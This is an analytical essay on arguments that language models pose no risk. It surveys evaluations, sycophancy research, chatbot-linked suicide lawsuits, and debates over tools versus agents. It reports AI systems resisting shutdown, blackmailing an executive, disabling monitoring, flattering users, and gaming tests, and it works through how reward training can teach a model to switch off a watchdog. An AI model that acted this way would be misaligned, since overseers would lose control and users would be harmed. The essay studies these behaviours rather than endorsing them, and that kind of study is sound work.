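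These authors conceded less in writing than the slogan "today's chatbots are harmless" would suggest. They granted A and mostly kept B and C, though in two cases a single sentence conceded more than the rest of the document did. But most of these texts were prepared in advance by people who expected critics to read them closely. Advocates talking to a sceptical friend or a television host were probably less careful.

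### The evidence that chatbots could not cause a catastrophe

Advocates had some test results to support the claim that today's chatbots were harmless. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI arranged for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. ARC concluded that it was "probably not yet capable of autonomously doing so". The tasks included running a phishing attack against a particular person and setting up a language model on a new server. ARC tested an earlier version of GPT-4 than the one released to the public, and the model had no special training for the tasks, so the result was only a reasonable indication.

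ARC's evaluators published fuller results a few months later, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). They connected GPT-4 and Claude to simple tools and gave the resulting agents 12 tasks, of which the agents completed only the easiest. The evaluators warned that these results did not give good assurance about the next generation of models. The tests also measured only ability, so a model's failure to set up a copy of itself on a server didn't show whether it was inclined to make one.

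By 2025 the same claim needed more qualification. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested five newer models and found that they "do not currently pose a credible threat of self-replication", but were improving rapidly. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 families of tasks. That is a generous measure, because a model can reach it by succeeding on only about 7% of attempts, if the attempts are independent. But a program that can easily retry may not need to be reliable. The models still had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies of themselves running.

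Besides copying itself, a model might contribute to a catastrophe by helping a malicious person make a weapon, which it could do through conversation alone, without any tools. Anthropic thought in 2023 that Claude 2 sometimes produced dangerous information that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to raise the risk much. In May 2025, 20 months after the "(yet)" of September 2023, the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make such weapons. It did not say that the model had definitely reached that level of ability.

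A does well on the four questions. It was true of the chatbots of 2023, as far as anyone can tell. Several years of use by hundreds of millions of people produced no catastrophe, which is probably better evidence than the tests were. Those who tied the claim to named models stayed within what they knew. Anthropic also described what would change its mind, and so gave readers something to check later. None of them had to withdraw the claim when models improved, though they did have to stop repeating it automatically. (Bengio was still placing major risks some years ahead after he founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025. Fortune reported his prediction as five to ten years, along with his advice to prepare in case they came sooner.)

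### Tendencies that people had already seen

Evidence against C already existed before any of these statements appeared. In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They used language models to write 154 large sets of test questions and paid people to check their quality. Some were multiple-choice questions about whether the model would accept being shut down. The researchers measured how strongly each model favoured the answer that expressed the tendency being tested.

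They compared models of different sizes, up to 52 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and with different amounts of post-training on human ratings. Larger models were more likely to say they wanted to avoid being shut down. So were models with more post-training, even though that training was supposed to make them more helpful and less harmful. Larger models were also more sycophantic. When a user described himself as a conservative or a liberal, for example, they tended to give the political answer he would probably like.

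Two months later, in February 2023, Microsoft gave early users a chatbot built into its Bing search engine. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published the chatbot's hidden instructions, asked what it thought of him. The chatbot searched for him online, called him a threat, and said that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own, because it had a duty to serve its users.

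That last reason is nearly Russell's coffee argument. But the system may not have reasoned that way, since the model could have learned from Russell's argument and the many stories like it on the internet. Roose had also pushed the chatbot by asking about its "shadow self", and people shared the strangest transcripts. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and limited conversations to five exchanges.

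This evidence consists only of words, and a model that picks "I'm not okay with being turned off" from a list probably does so by predicting which answer belongs there. But that doesn't explain why further training on human ratings should shift the prediction towards self-preservation. If training produces an assistant that talks as if it wants to survive, it is worth knowing how that assistant behaves when it can also take actions.

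In its March essay, Anthropic had asked whether such outputs were "harmless regurgitation" of near-identical training text or had become part of how the model portrayed AI assistants in general. In August 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at the company offered a partial answer in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They used a mathematical approximation to estimate which training passages most affected a given output, including one in which a model said that it did not want to be shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the influential passages shared some words with the answer but were otherwise irrelevant. For a 52-billion-parameter model, they were about survival and AIs with humanlike emotions. The larger model was apparently drawing on ideas in its training text, not just copying phrases. This does not show that it wanted anything, and the human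 writing that Drexler and Heylighen pointed to as a source of such talk seems to explain much of the answer.

Other work gives reasons to be careful with the original percentages. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran the sycophancy questions on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found no sycophancy at any size, so that result did not hold for every company's models. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that models often answer political questionnaires differently when they aren't forced to choose from a list. Answers to questions about shutdown may change in a similar way. Multiple-choice answers are therefore weak evidence about what a system would do with real tools, and the later experiments in which agents interfered with their own shutdown are much better evidence.

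Sycophancy is different, because a chatbot that flatters people is already doing what the researchers were worried about, and it needs only words to do it. In October 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five leading assistants. They found that it arises partly because the people whose ratings guide post-training sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

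OpenAI then ran into the problem on a very large scale when it updated GPT-4o, the standard model in ChatGPT at the time, on 25 April 2025. The model became so flattering that the company began to reverse the update three days later. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. It admitted that the tests it used to decide whether to release a model didn't include one for sycophancy, although Perez and colleagues had published such a test 28 months earlier.

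C was therefore false when advocates granted it, and after December 2022 there was published evidence against it. It was also a poor basis for predicting later products, since at least one of the tendencies it ruled out became a serious fault in a more capable one. Anyone who had conceded C had a claim to withdraw, but Anthropic did not, because it had named sycophancy as a possible preview of later problems. An advocate who wanted to be cautious about the shutdown answers could have said that nobody yet knew what they meant.

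### Harm through conversation alone

The news report that the Future of Life Institute mentioned was a March 2023 story in the Belgian newspaper La Libre about a man who killed himself after six weeks of conversations, largely about climate change, with a chatbot on an app called Chai. His widow believed he would still be alive without the chatbot. A single report can't establish what caused his death, but it was a reason not to grant B until someone had investigated, and at that point hardly anyone had.

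Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 over the death of her son Sewell Setzer, who was 14 and had become deeply attached to one of Character.AI's chatbots. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, who was 16. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against OpenAI were filed on a single day that November, four of them over deaths.

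A complaint gives one side's account, and a settlement doesn't establish that the account is true. But on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Microsoft had said much the same about Bing two and a half years earlier.

It is also hard to tell from individual deaths how much difference chatbots make. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Some would have died whatever the chatbot wrote, and it may have helped others stay alive. But with this many people, even a small change in the chatbot's behaviour could affect a large number of them, for better or worse.

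Experiments give cleaner evidence of harm, though of harms much smaller than those in the lawsuits. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with either a flattering or a less flattering model. Those who got the flattering one came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more, so a company that trains its models on users' ratings could make them more flattering.

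The attachment also helped keep GPT-4o running. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, some of them describing the loss of a friend or partner, and within days the company brought the old model back for paying customers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and users campaigned again, without success. Self-preservation in the behavioural sense can have any cause, so GPT-4o's warmth arguably counted as self-preservation for about six months. Nothing suggests that the model was aiming for this. People liked how it talked to them, and OpenAI brought it back because it wanted to keep its customers. But the usual objection, that a system with no goals can do nothing to keep itself running, doesn't account for this possibility.

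B holds up less well than A, though the case against it took longer to build than the case against C. In early 2023 there was little evidence about whether talking to a chatbot could cause serious harm, so an advocate who granted B was guessing. By late 2025 B was no longer defensible as a general claim about chatbots, even if some of the lawsuits fail, because OpenAI had withdrawn a model update partly over the risk to vulnerable users. B was also a poor basis for prediction, since it gave no reason to expect that chatbots that were better at conversation would be more dangerous to some users. Bengio gave such a reason when he warned about manipulative emotional bonds, in the same document in which he called existing systems "already safe".

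## Placing all the risk in future agents

Advocates who granted that the chatbots of 2023 could not cause a catastrophe usually said that language models were not agents and that the danger would come from future systems that were. A critic could accept this view of ChatGPT and still have reason to worry about those later systems.

People who say the risk lies in future agents have meant two different things. One is a forecast that companies will build agents out of language models and that these agents will be more dangerous than chatbots. The other is that text predictors are a safe kind of machine and agents are a different, unsafe kind.

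*AI 2027* is a 2025 forecast scenario in which companies deliberately train their models for agency. A forecaster can describe this future without an opinion on whether a predictor can have goals. But an advocate who draws a boundary between predictors and agents accepts premise 2 of the objection, that a system which has learned only to predict has no goals of its own. The concession covers every such system, present or future. When somebody connects a language model to tools, as the forecaster expected, this advocate has to explain what turned a predictor into an agent.

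### The tool AI debate

The boundary is older than chatbots. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, the AI risk organisation where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked. A forum post called *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument about tools and agents. His main example was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes, displays the best one, and leaves the driver to decide. He described the two kinds of program like this:

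- a tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given the data it has, and then explains that action to the user;
- an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

Programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all existing software, so Karnofsky thought people should expect advanced AI to work as a tool by default. He said that describing a tool as wanting something was "a category error".

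Karnofsky's tool searches for the action that scores best, which a base model is not built to do, and lacks only the means to carry that action out. Advocates who later said that language models are not agents often meant something else, that a predictor doesn't choose its words for their effects at all. Advocates rarely said whether they were distinguishing reporting from acting or imitating people from choosing whatever gets results.

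Yudkowsky's reply focused on the step where the tool explains its answer. On a hard problem, a person often can't check the answer. A chess program's full reason for moving a pawn may be a tree of billions of positions, so the tool has to select what to show the user, and its rule for selecting can be wrong in the same ways as an agent's goal. He borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program does nothing but display a message that death is certain and close. The patient gives up and dies, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

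This is a good objection to Karnofsky's design because it picks answers by their score. The objection is weaker against a system that only continues a document as a person might, and neither man was discussing such systems in 2012.

Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally takes the form of advice, since computers reallocate memory without waiting for a user's approval. In the comments on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator said that he first writes a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible. He called the path from question-answerer to tool to agent "a natural progression".

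Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to outrace their rivals. He answered that the remedy would then be security measures against reckless developers, who would be unlikely to use anyone's theory of safe agents.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen turned the administrator's observation into a general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. Part of the argument is about speed. Suppose a trade takes ten seconds, five for the program and five for the person who approves it. If engineers make the program ten times faster, the trade takes 5.5 seconds, and the person accounts for 91% of the delay. While the person stays, a faster program can never more than double the firm's trading speed. So the better the AI gets, the more the firm gains by removing the person.

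Gwern also argues that a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think will usually learn more than one that takes whatever people give it. And since an agent can always decline to act, it should in principle match any tool and sometimes beat it.

That last step concerns only performance. An agent that can do everything a tool can do may still be less safe, and Gwern accepts that regulation or fear of disaster could slow or even stop the shift from tools to agents. Still, the essay's forecast has held up very well. Gwern later added that the danger of planning inside a supposed tool had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, proved very good at imitating agents purely by predicting text.

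### How language models revived the distinction

For a few years, the argument for AI risk seemed not to fit the leading systems. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 lecture updating his book on existential risk, Toby Ord recalled that the leading systems at the time of the book were game players, trained by reinforcement learning to pursue victory however hard an opponent resisted. Language models had since replaced them, and these "are not (inherently) agents". Ord said the classic threat scenario, which his book had used, therefore "doesn't directly apply".

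In the next paragraph Ord said it looked as though people would be able to turn language models into powerful agents. So he made the forecast too, and his distinction was modest, since "inherently" means only that a language model need not be an agent. He wanted the distinction for practical reasons. The first laboratories to build very capable AI might keep it in a non-agent form and use it for safety work. Or governments might outlaw advanced agents and allow other AI, which would require regulators to be able to tell the two apart.

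In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein accepted that language models have goals. They thought these goals were vaguely human, because the models imitate people, and that the models did not seem to be "maximizers of any kind". Bostrom had imagined an AI that makes a million paperclips and then consumes the solar system to check its count. Salib and Goldstein found it hard to picture Claude 4 or GPT-5 doing that, and said this seemed to refute concerns about instrumental convergence.

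That goes too far. Only a system that never treats its task as finished would recount paperclips for ever, but a system whose task has an end can still have a reason to disable its off switch. Russell's coffee robot needs to fetch only one cup of coffee, and it can't do that if someone switches it off first.

Salib and Goldstein were more careful about future models. They pointed out that developers also train newer "reasoning" models on problems a computer can check, which resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games. They warned that this training might make models behave less like humans again.

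Informal forum replies tended to state the boundary with fewer qualifications. One advocate told a sceptic that current language models were unlikely to be dangerous at all. The advocate added that language models themselves would probably not be dangerous, however smart they became, until people extended them to pursue goals persistently, which developers were already working hard to do. The advocate correctly predicted that extension, but conceded in principle that greater intelligence alone would probably not make a language model dangerous.

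Later in the same thread, the advocate explained that the surrounding software could easily keep a language model working towards a goal by inserting a reminder of the goal into the text every so often. If that is enough, the harmless machine and the dangerous one differ only by a line of text, and it is hard to see why they should count as different kinds of machine.

### How a chatbot becomes an agent

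Suppose someone wants to shrink 1,000 photographs on an office server. The server has a watchdog, a small program that stops any job after ten minutes. A language model can go in four stages from advising on this task to carrying it out.

1. **The model gives advice.** It writes a command that would shrink the photographs. The person reads the command, decides whether it looks sensible, and types it in.
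2. **Software runs the text.** A developer adds a short program that finds any command in the model's output and runs it. The model itself hasn't changed, and still only assigns probabilities to tokens.
3. **Software feeds back the result.** The program adds a line to the text saying that the watchdog stopped the job with 640 photographs done. The model predicts what comes next. In the records that engineers leave online, what comes next is usually another attempt, so the model writes one. It might start a new job for the other 360 photographs, or it might switch off the watchdog.
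4. **Training rewards finished jobs.** The developer has the model attempt the task many times, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the successful attempts more likely.

By the third stage, the system steers weakly towards an outcome, because it tries something else when it meets an obstacle, though it may lose track of the task after a few attempts. The fourth stage makes the steering more reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that at first the model leaves the watchdog alone in 95% of attempts and finishes the task in 40% of those. In the other 5%, it switches the watchdog off and finishes the task in 90% of those.

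Under the simplest possible training rule, each method becomes as common in the next round as it was among the successes in this one. Out of every 1,000 attempts in the first round, 380 succeed with the watchdog on and 45 succeed with it off. The model will therefore switch it off in 45/425, or about 11%, of its next attempts. Each round multiplies the odds of switching it off by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. The share of attempts with the watchdog off rises from 5% to 11%, 21%, 37% and then 57% after four rounds, and reaches 97% after eight.

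Nobody asked the model to turn off the watchdog or rewarded it directly for doing so. Unlike the coffee robot, the model doesn't have to weigh its options, because the training procedure in effect compares them across many attempts. LeCun's 2019 remark that trained systems act "with no regards to the objective" could be true of this model even though it turned off the watchdog.

A developer can counter this by marking as failed any attempt that touches the watchdog. If an inspection catches a fraction d of these attempts, the success rate of switching the watchdog off falls to 0.9 × (1 − d), and the habit still spreads as long as d is below 5/9, or about 56%. Real training rules are gentler than this one and often hold the model close to where it started, but models do take shortcuts. In a November 2025 interview, Metacast's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord described models that could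 see the three tests their program had to pass and wrote a program that passed those three and did nothing else.

In the second stage, a few lines of ordinary software turn the model's reports into actions. The fourth stage gradually shifts the model from imitating people toward choosing whatever gets results. After that stage, premise 1 of the objection is false because training has taught the model more than prediction, and premise 2 no longer describes the model.

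The claim that agents were still to come was already slightly out of date by spring 2023. ARC had run GPT-4 in a loop with tools before the model's release that March, and within weeks hobbyists were doing the same with AutoGPT, but these agents failed at nearly all difficult tasks. Heavy training on task success came later, with the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024.

Ord gave much the same account in the Metacast interview. He said early models such as GPT-3 had no aims in the world. In his account, training on human ratings added a little agency, but the model was optimizing only its next reply, to please people. Training on programming and mathematics then made the systems "more like agents again", which he found "quite sad". He had no claim to withdraw, because he had said in 2024 that this could happen.

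The best-known measurements of how much agents can do alone come from METR, the evaluation group that grew out of ARC's testing team. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a given AI system succeeds half the time. In an April talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) said this length had doubled about every seven months for five years. It was about an hour for the best model METR had tested by then.

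In February 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete, half the time, tasks that take people more than ten hours. A seven-month doubling time would have predicted a little over three hours. The margin of error was very wide because the model could already do most of the tasks in the set, and many jobs require a success rate higher than half. Even so, people were already paying for agents by then, so any advocate who still placed them in the future was out of date.

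### Whether prediction alone is safe

So far the boundary has failed because predictors turned into agents. Even a pure predictor, with no tools and no further training, may never have been as safe as the boundary implies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) made the most detailed case for this. Evan Hubinger had joined Anthropic by then.

They begin by distinguishing what a model was trained to do from what it learned. A model that predicts text well might be a loose collection of rules of thumb, a general model of the world, or even a deceptive agent that predicts well because doing so serves its purposes. They argue that if we know only that a model was trained to predict, we can't safely do anything with it, because we don't know how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. This directly challenges premise 2, which infers what a system is from how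 it was trained.

They then assume the favourable case, in which the model really is just a predictor. It gives the best prediction available and doesn't, for example, try to make the world easier to predict. They compare such a model to one that predicts what a camera will show. If a thief would steal a diamond and put up a screen with a picture of the diamond on it, the model will correctly predict that the camera will show a diamond. Someone who chose plans based on those predictions could choose a very bad plan even though the predictions were correct.

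For a language model, the "camera" is the process that collects text from the internet. Given a prompt, the model predicts what text would probably follow if those words had appeared online. Hubinger and colleagues worried most that the most likely author of that text might be another AI.

As an invented example, suppose a user prompts a model with the opening of a brilliant paper dated 2035, and the model assigns a 10% probability to any given paper from that year being written by an AI. If AI-written papers are 20 times as likely as human-written ones to be that good, the chance that an AI wrote this one is (0.1 × 20) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1), or about 69%. The user wanted the work of a great scientist, but will probably get a prediction of what a powerful AI would write. If that AI would have hidden something harmful in the paper, an accurate prediction would contain it too.

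The predictor in this example has no goals, but the text it produces may still serve somebody's goals. This is a more worrying form of Gwern's point about GPT-3. How likely it is depends on how much a model can infer beyond its training data, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* was written with future models in mind. Other theorists have examined the scenarios in which a hidden part of an imitator takes over its behaviour, and found all of them implausible.

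Hubinger and colleagues thought that carefully prompted predictors were the safest known way to get somewhat superhuman work out of AI, partly because prediction is a simple training goal. An advocate in 2023 could also have said that prediction is probably safer than the alternatives. That would have conceded much less than placing all the risk in future agents.

### Bengio's and Byrnes's boundaries

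Some researchers, most prominently Bengio, believe in a boundary between safe and dangerous kinds of AI and have thought about it carefully. In his April 2025 talk, Bengio said that "all of the loss of control scenarios" involve agentic AI, by which he meant AI that seeks goals. Out of context, that could be mistaken for a claim that language models are safe.

But Bengio does not consider today's language models safely non-agentic. He thinks they may absorb human intentions, including the intention to stay alive, from the text they learn to complete, and that reinforcement learning may add more. He compares current training to that of an actor, who first learns to imitate people and then to please them. He would rather train something like a psychologist, who tries to explain why people say what they do.

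*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. One part of it generates theories that might explain the data, and another uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Suppose the data contain a job applicant saying "I agree with you." A language model learns that applicants say such things. Scientist AI would record only that the applicant said it, then weigh possible explanations, such as that the applicant agrees or that the applicant wants the job. This is meant to avoid the problem that a text predictor produces what somebody would write, which may not be true.

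Scientist AI is meant to help with research and to act as a guardrail. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and block it if that probability is too high. Bengio argues that a guardrail has to predict well but doesn't need goals of its own. A guardrail with goals might side with the agent it is supposed to check.

Much of the plan is meant to keep the system from developing agency. The training objective must not depend on the system's effects on the real world. For some questions, the system would answer about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist, because an election forecast, for example, could change how people vote. Bengio said in the talk that it isn't obvious anyone can build this. He sees the absence of goals as something engineers would have to achieve, whereas according to premise 2 it follows automatically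 from prediction.

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) had proposed a related design, in which advanced AI would be provided as a range of services instead of one goal-directed agent. Both designs face the pressures that Gwern described. A company that finds a slow, cautious adviser less profitable than an agent will want the agent. Bengio's guardrail is partly an answer to that, since he assumes that people will build agents anyway.

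The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects the danger he works on to come from "brain-like" AI, a type of reinforcement learning agent that plans with a model of the world, rather than from language models. He makes this distinction in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

Byrnes reasons that an AI which does impressive things must somehow be finding the right actions, since random ones would fail. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the system has preferences about the future and searches for actions that satisfy them, which he calls consequentialism, or it imitates people who already know what to do. In his view, consequentialist systems are ruthless by default because they look for whatever works, but imitators aren't, since most people aren't ruthless. He thinks language models get nearly all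 their abilities from imitation.

That concedes a good deal to the critics about present models, but it does not reassure Byrnes. He says that if language models remain imitators, they will never reach superintelligence, and some other design will. If somebody does make them superintelligent, it will be by making them consequentialist, which will also make them dangerous. His concession applies only while the models remain imitators, so a listener knows to watch for them becoming consequentialist.

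The weak point in Byrnes's argument is his estimate of how much reward training contributes. One reader objected in the comments that this training makes up a growing share of how companies build language models, and that studies playing down its effect may be out of date. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* refers to a "thin layer" of consequentialism from reward training. Ord said in November 2025 that the same training was already taking models past human level on some coding and mathematics tasks. Progress since then has favoured Ord's account, and reward training probably adds more consequentialism than Byrnes supposed.

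In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes also complains that campaigns to slow AI down concentrate on the wrong kind of system, language models. This lets researchers who are trying to replace language models with something more powerful say that they dislike language models too, and present their own work as the safe alternative. He thinks these researchers are mostly sincere, and that their work is the most dangerous of all.

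### LeCun and Bengio in 2026

LeCun is the best-known researcher trying to replace language models, and Byrnes has argued that his proposed design has an unsolved alignment problem. According to a description reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, LeCun discusses in an interview why he believes language models are "intrinsically unsafe" and where he disagrees with Hinton and Bengio. In a public exchange with Bengio in February 2026, LeCun said language models are unsafe because they lack objectives.

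So LeCun accepts something very close to premise 2 and draws the opposite moral from it. For most critics, a system without goals has no reason to resist anyone and is therefore safe. For LeCun, a system without objectives gives its designers nowhere to put a safeguard. In the coffee example, the designer controls the robot through k, the penalty for touching the switch. A text predictor has no k. It has only tendencies that training has made more or less likely, and nobody can be sure they will hold in a new situation. (The danger he has in mind seems to be unreliable behaviour, since he had said only a few months earlier that language models pose no existential threat at present.)

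In his 2025 paper and talk, Bengio takes nearly the opposite position. He and his colleagues argue that nobody knows how to write down an objective without loopholes, and that even a harmless-looking one can give a capable agent reasons to preserve itself and seek power. On that view, LeCun's remedy adds what makes an AI system dangerous. Bengio would also disagree that language models have no goals.

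LeCun and Bengio would also handle the watchdog differently. LeCun would build a system that plans how to shrink the photographs and whose objective forbids it to touch the watchdog. That works if the designer remembers to include the watchdog and everything else on the server that matters. Bengio would have a separate system without goals examine each command before it runs, which works if that system can recognise a harmful command and really has no goals. Neither would leave the model as it is on the grounds that it only predicts text.

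## Treating self-preservation as something only a human instruction can cause

Advocates can also answer the objection by agreeing that a language model has no wish to survive, then arguing that someone reckless or malicious will eventually give it one. On this view, the danger comes from misuse, in which a person deliberately directs an AI system to do harm.

This reply rests on only two premises, that some people do terrible or foolish things and that AI systems increasingly do what people tell them. Hardly anyone disputes either. A sceptic who thinks computers want nothing can still accept the reply, because it only assumes that people have goals.

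This reply concedes the objection for every system that nobody has told to survive. An advocate who argues this way appears to warn about the same danger as Stuart Russell's coffee argument, but has given that argument up. Russell argued that a robot told only to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were off.

The reply also changes what a developer should do. If a system protects itself only when ordered to, the developer has to keep powerful models away from malicious users and train them to refuse harmful requests, and a company with honest customers has little to test. But if ordinary tasks can also lead a system to protect itself, even that company has to watch what its model does during them.

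Some critics of AI risk arguments hold almost the same view. In the comments on his Human Progress essay, Boudry wrote that an AI system has no drive to preserve itself unless people deliberately build or evolve one. His example was a drone ordered to find a target and blow itself up. Another commenter pointed out that the drone can't carry out this order if something destroys it on the way. A reader who liked the essay concluded that AIs will be a serious threat only "if we deliberately make them so". An advocate who relies on the misuse reply disagrees with that reader only about how likely people are to make AIs a threat deliberately.

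### Bengio on reckless and malicious people

In the 2019 exchange *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Bengio asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would release a dangerous AI out of stupidity or, more likely, greed. He thought this worrying even without superintelligent machines. But he presented it as an additional issue and went on discussing mismatched objectives.

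Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (May 2023) gave malicious people a much larger role. He wrote that the simplest scenario to understand is one in which a recipe for a rogue AI is widely available and one or a few "genocidal humans" are enough to build one. He noted that people had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months, and that almost anyone can state a goal in plain language. He thought this argument alone would justify massive investment in prevention.

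The next part of Bengio's essay describes a "broader and less well understood" set of cases, in which people give an AI an acceptable goal and it adopts a harmful subgoal. For example, a military system ordered to destroy an enemy's computer infrastructure might come to treat the enemy's people as obstacles. Bengio admitted that this process is not as simple or as clear as the way people become bad actors, which is probably why the misuse reply is so tempting in a short conversation.

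A month later Bengio put both concerns into a poll, in his FAQ on catastrophic risks. He asked readers to estimate the probabilities of four statements, which in shortened form are:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong self-preservation goal or with subgoals of its own.
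- D: existing defences will protect us even if B or C happens.

The chance of catastrophe is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent.

Statement C covers both a person ordering the system to survive and a person giving it some other goal from which it develops subgoals. With invented values of 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.5 for D, the result is 0.5 × 0.52 × 0.5, or 13%. A reader who thinks that machines protect themselves only on orders will ignore the second case and lower C, perhaps to 0.1, which reduces the result to 7%. On these numbers, the concession cuts the estimated risk nearly in half before the reader has looked at any evidence about how AI systems behave.

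The FAQ also mentions ChaosGPT, a stunt from the spring of 2023 in which an anonymous user instructed AutoGPT to destroy humanity and attain immortality, among other goals. The attempt failed. Bengio used it to answer the question of why anybody would tell a computer to destroy humanity, and it answers that well, since somebody had just done so "as a joke for now". It is a poor answer to why a machine would resist shutdown, because it shows only that a person can give the order, which the sceptic never denied.

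Bengio gave two answers to the question about survival instincts. He said nobody could rule out someone programming a survival goal into a superhuman AI, and that self-preservation might also emerge because it helps with almost any other goal. Because he didn't treat human instructions as the only cause, he could later tell The Guardian that frontier models "already show signs of self-preservation in experimental settings", as Landymore reports in *AI Godfather Warns That It’s Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation*. An advocate who had given only the first answer would have had to revise it before making that claim.

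### Four causes of self-preserving behaviour

Suppose an agent is copying a company's files to a new server and finds an email saying that an administrator will switch it off at five o'clock. It interferes with the shutdown. There are at least four possible causes:

1. A direct order. The agent's instructions say not to let anyone switch it off.
2. An ordinary task that survival would help. The instructions say only to copy the files, the agent can't finish by five, and it treats the shutdown as an obstacle.
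3. Imitation of human writing. In stories, an AI that discovers it is about to be switched off seldom waits quietly until five o'clock, and the model continues the story.
4. Training that rewarded finishing tasks. As in the watchdog example, the model acquired a habit of getting past whatever stops a job.

Only the direct order is misuse, and only if the person means harm. An engineer who types "keep running whatever happens" may just be careless. In the other three cases, nobody asked for the interference, and a company could vet every user and still not prevent it.

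Researchers can partly tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. If the task is the cause, the resistance should disappear when the shutdown comes after the task is finished. If the model is continuing a story, the resistance should vary with how much the situation reads like one, even when the incentives stay the same. To test the effect of training that rewards finished tasks, researchers would ideally compare the same model before and after that training, but outsiders can rarely get both versions.

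The causes can also work together. A model may have learned from stories that machines resist shutdown, learned in training to overcome obstacles, and then been given a task where both apply. In most experiments so far, researchers can rule out a direct order as the cause, but few other causes.

### Threats of replacement

In December 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research published tests of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers gave o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find messages saying it was not performing as intended and would soon be replaced. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2% of runs, and tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5%. When the researchers removed the strong wording, attempts to disable monitoring fell below 1% but did not stop.

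Apollo described these as tests of what o1 could do, not what it was inclined to do. Critics have said that such experiments nudge the model into playing a villain, in one case by telling it that only its goal mattered. The criticism is fair when applied to the rates. Telling a model to pursue a goal above all else is close to ordering it to resist, so the 2% and 5% figures are weak evidence about ordinary use. But nobody told o1 to survive, and the nudge doesn't easily explain the few attempts under milder wording. The other three causes all remain possible.

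*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes a gentler set-up that Anthropic tried in June 2025 with 16 models from several companies. Each model worked as an email agent at a fictional company, usually with a harmless goal such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. It could learn from the emails that an executive named Kyle planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Five leading models from five companies blackmailed Kyle in 79% to 96% of runs. In control runs with no threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone.

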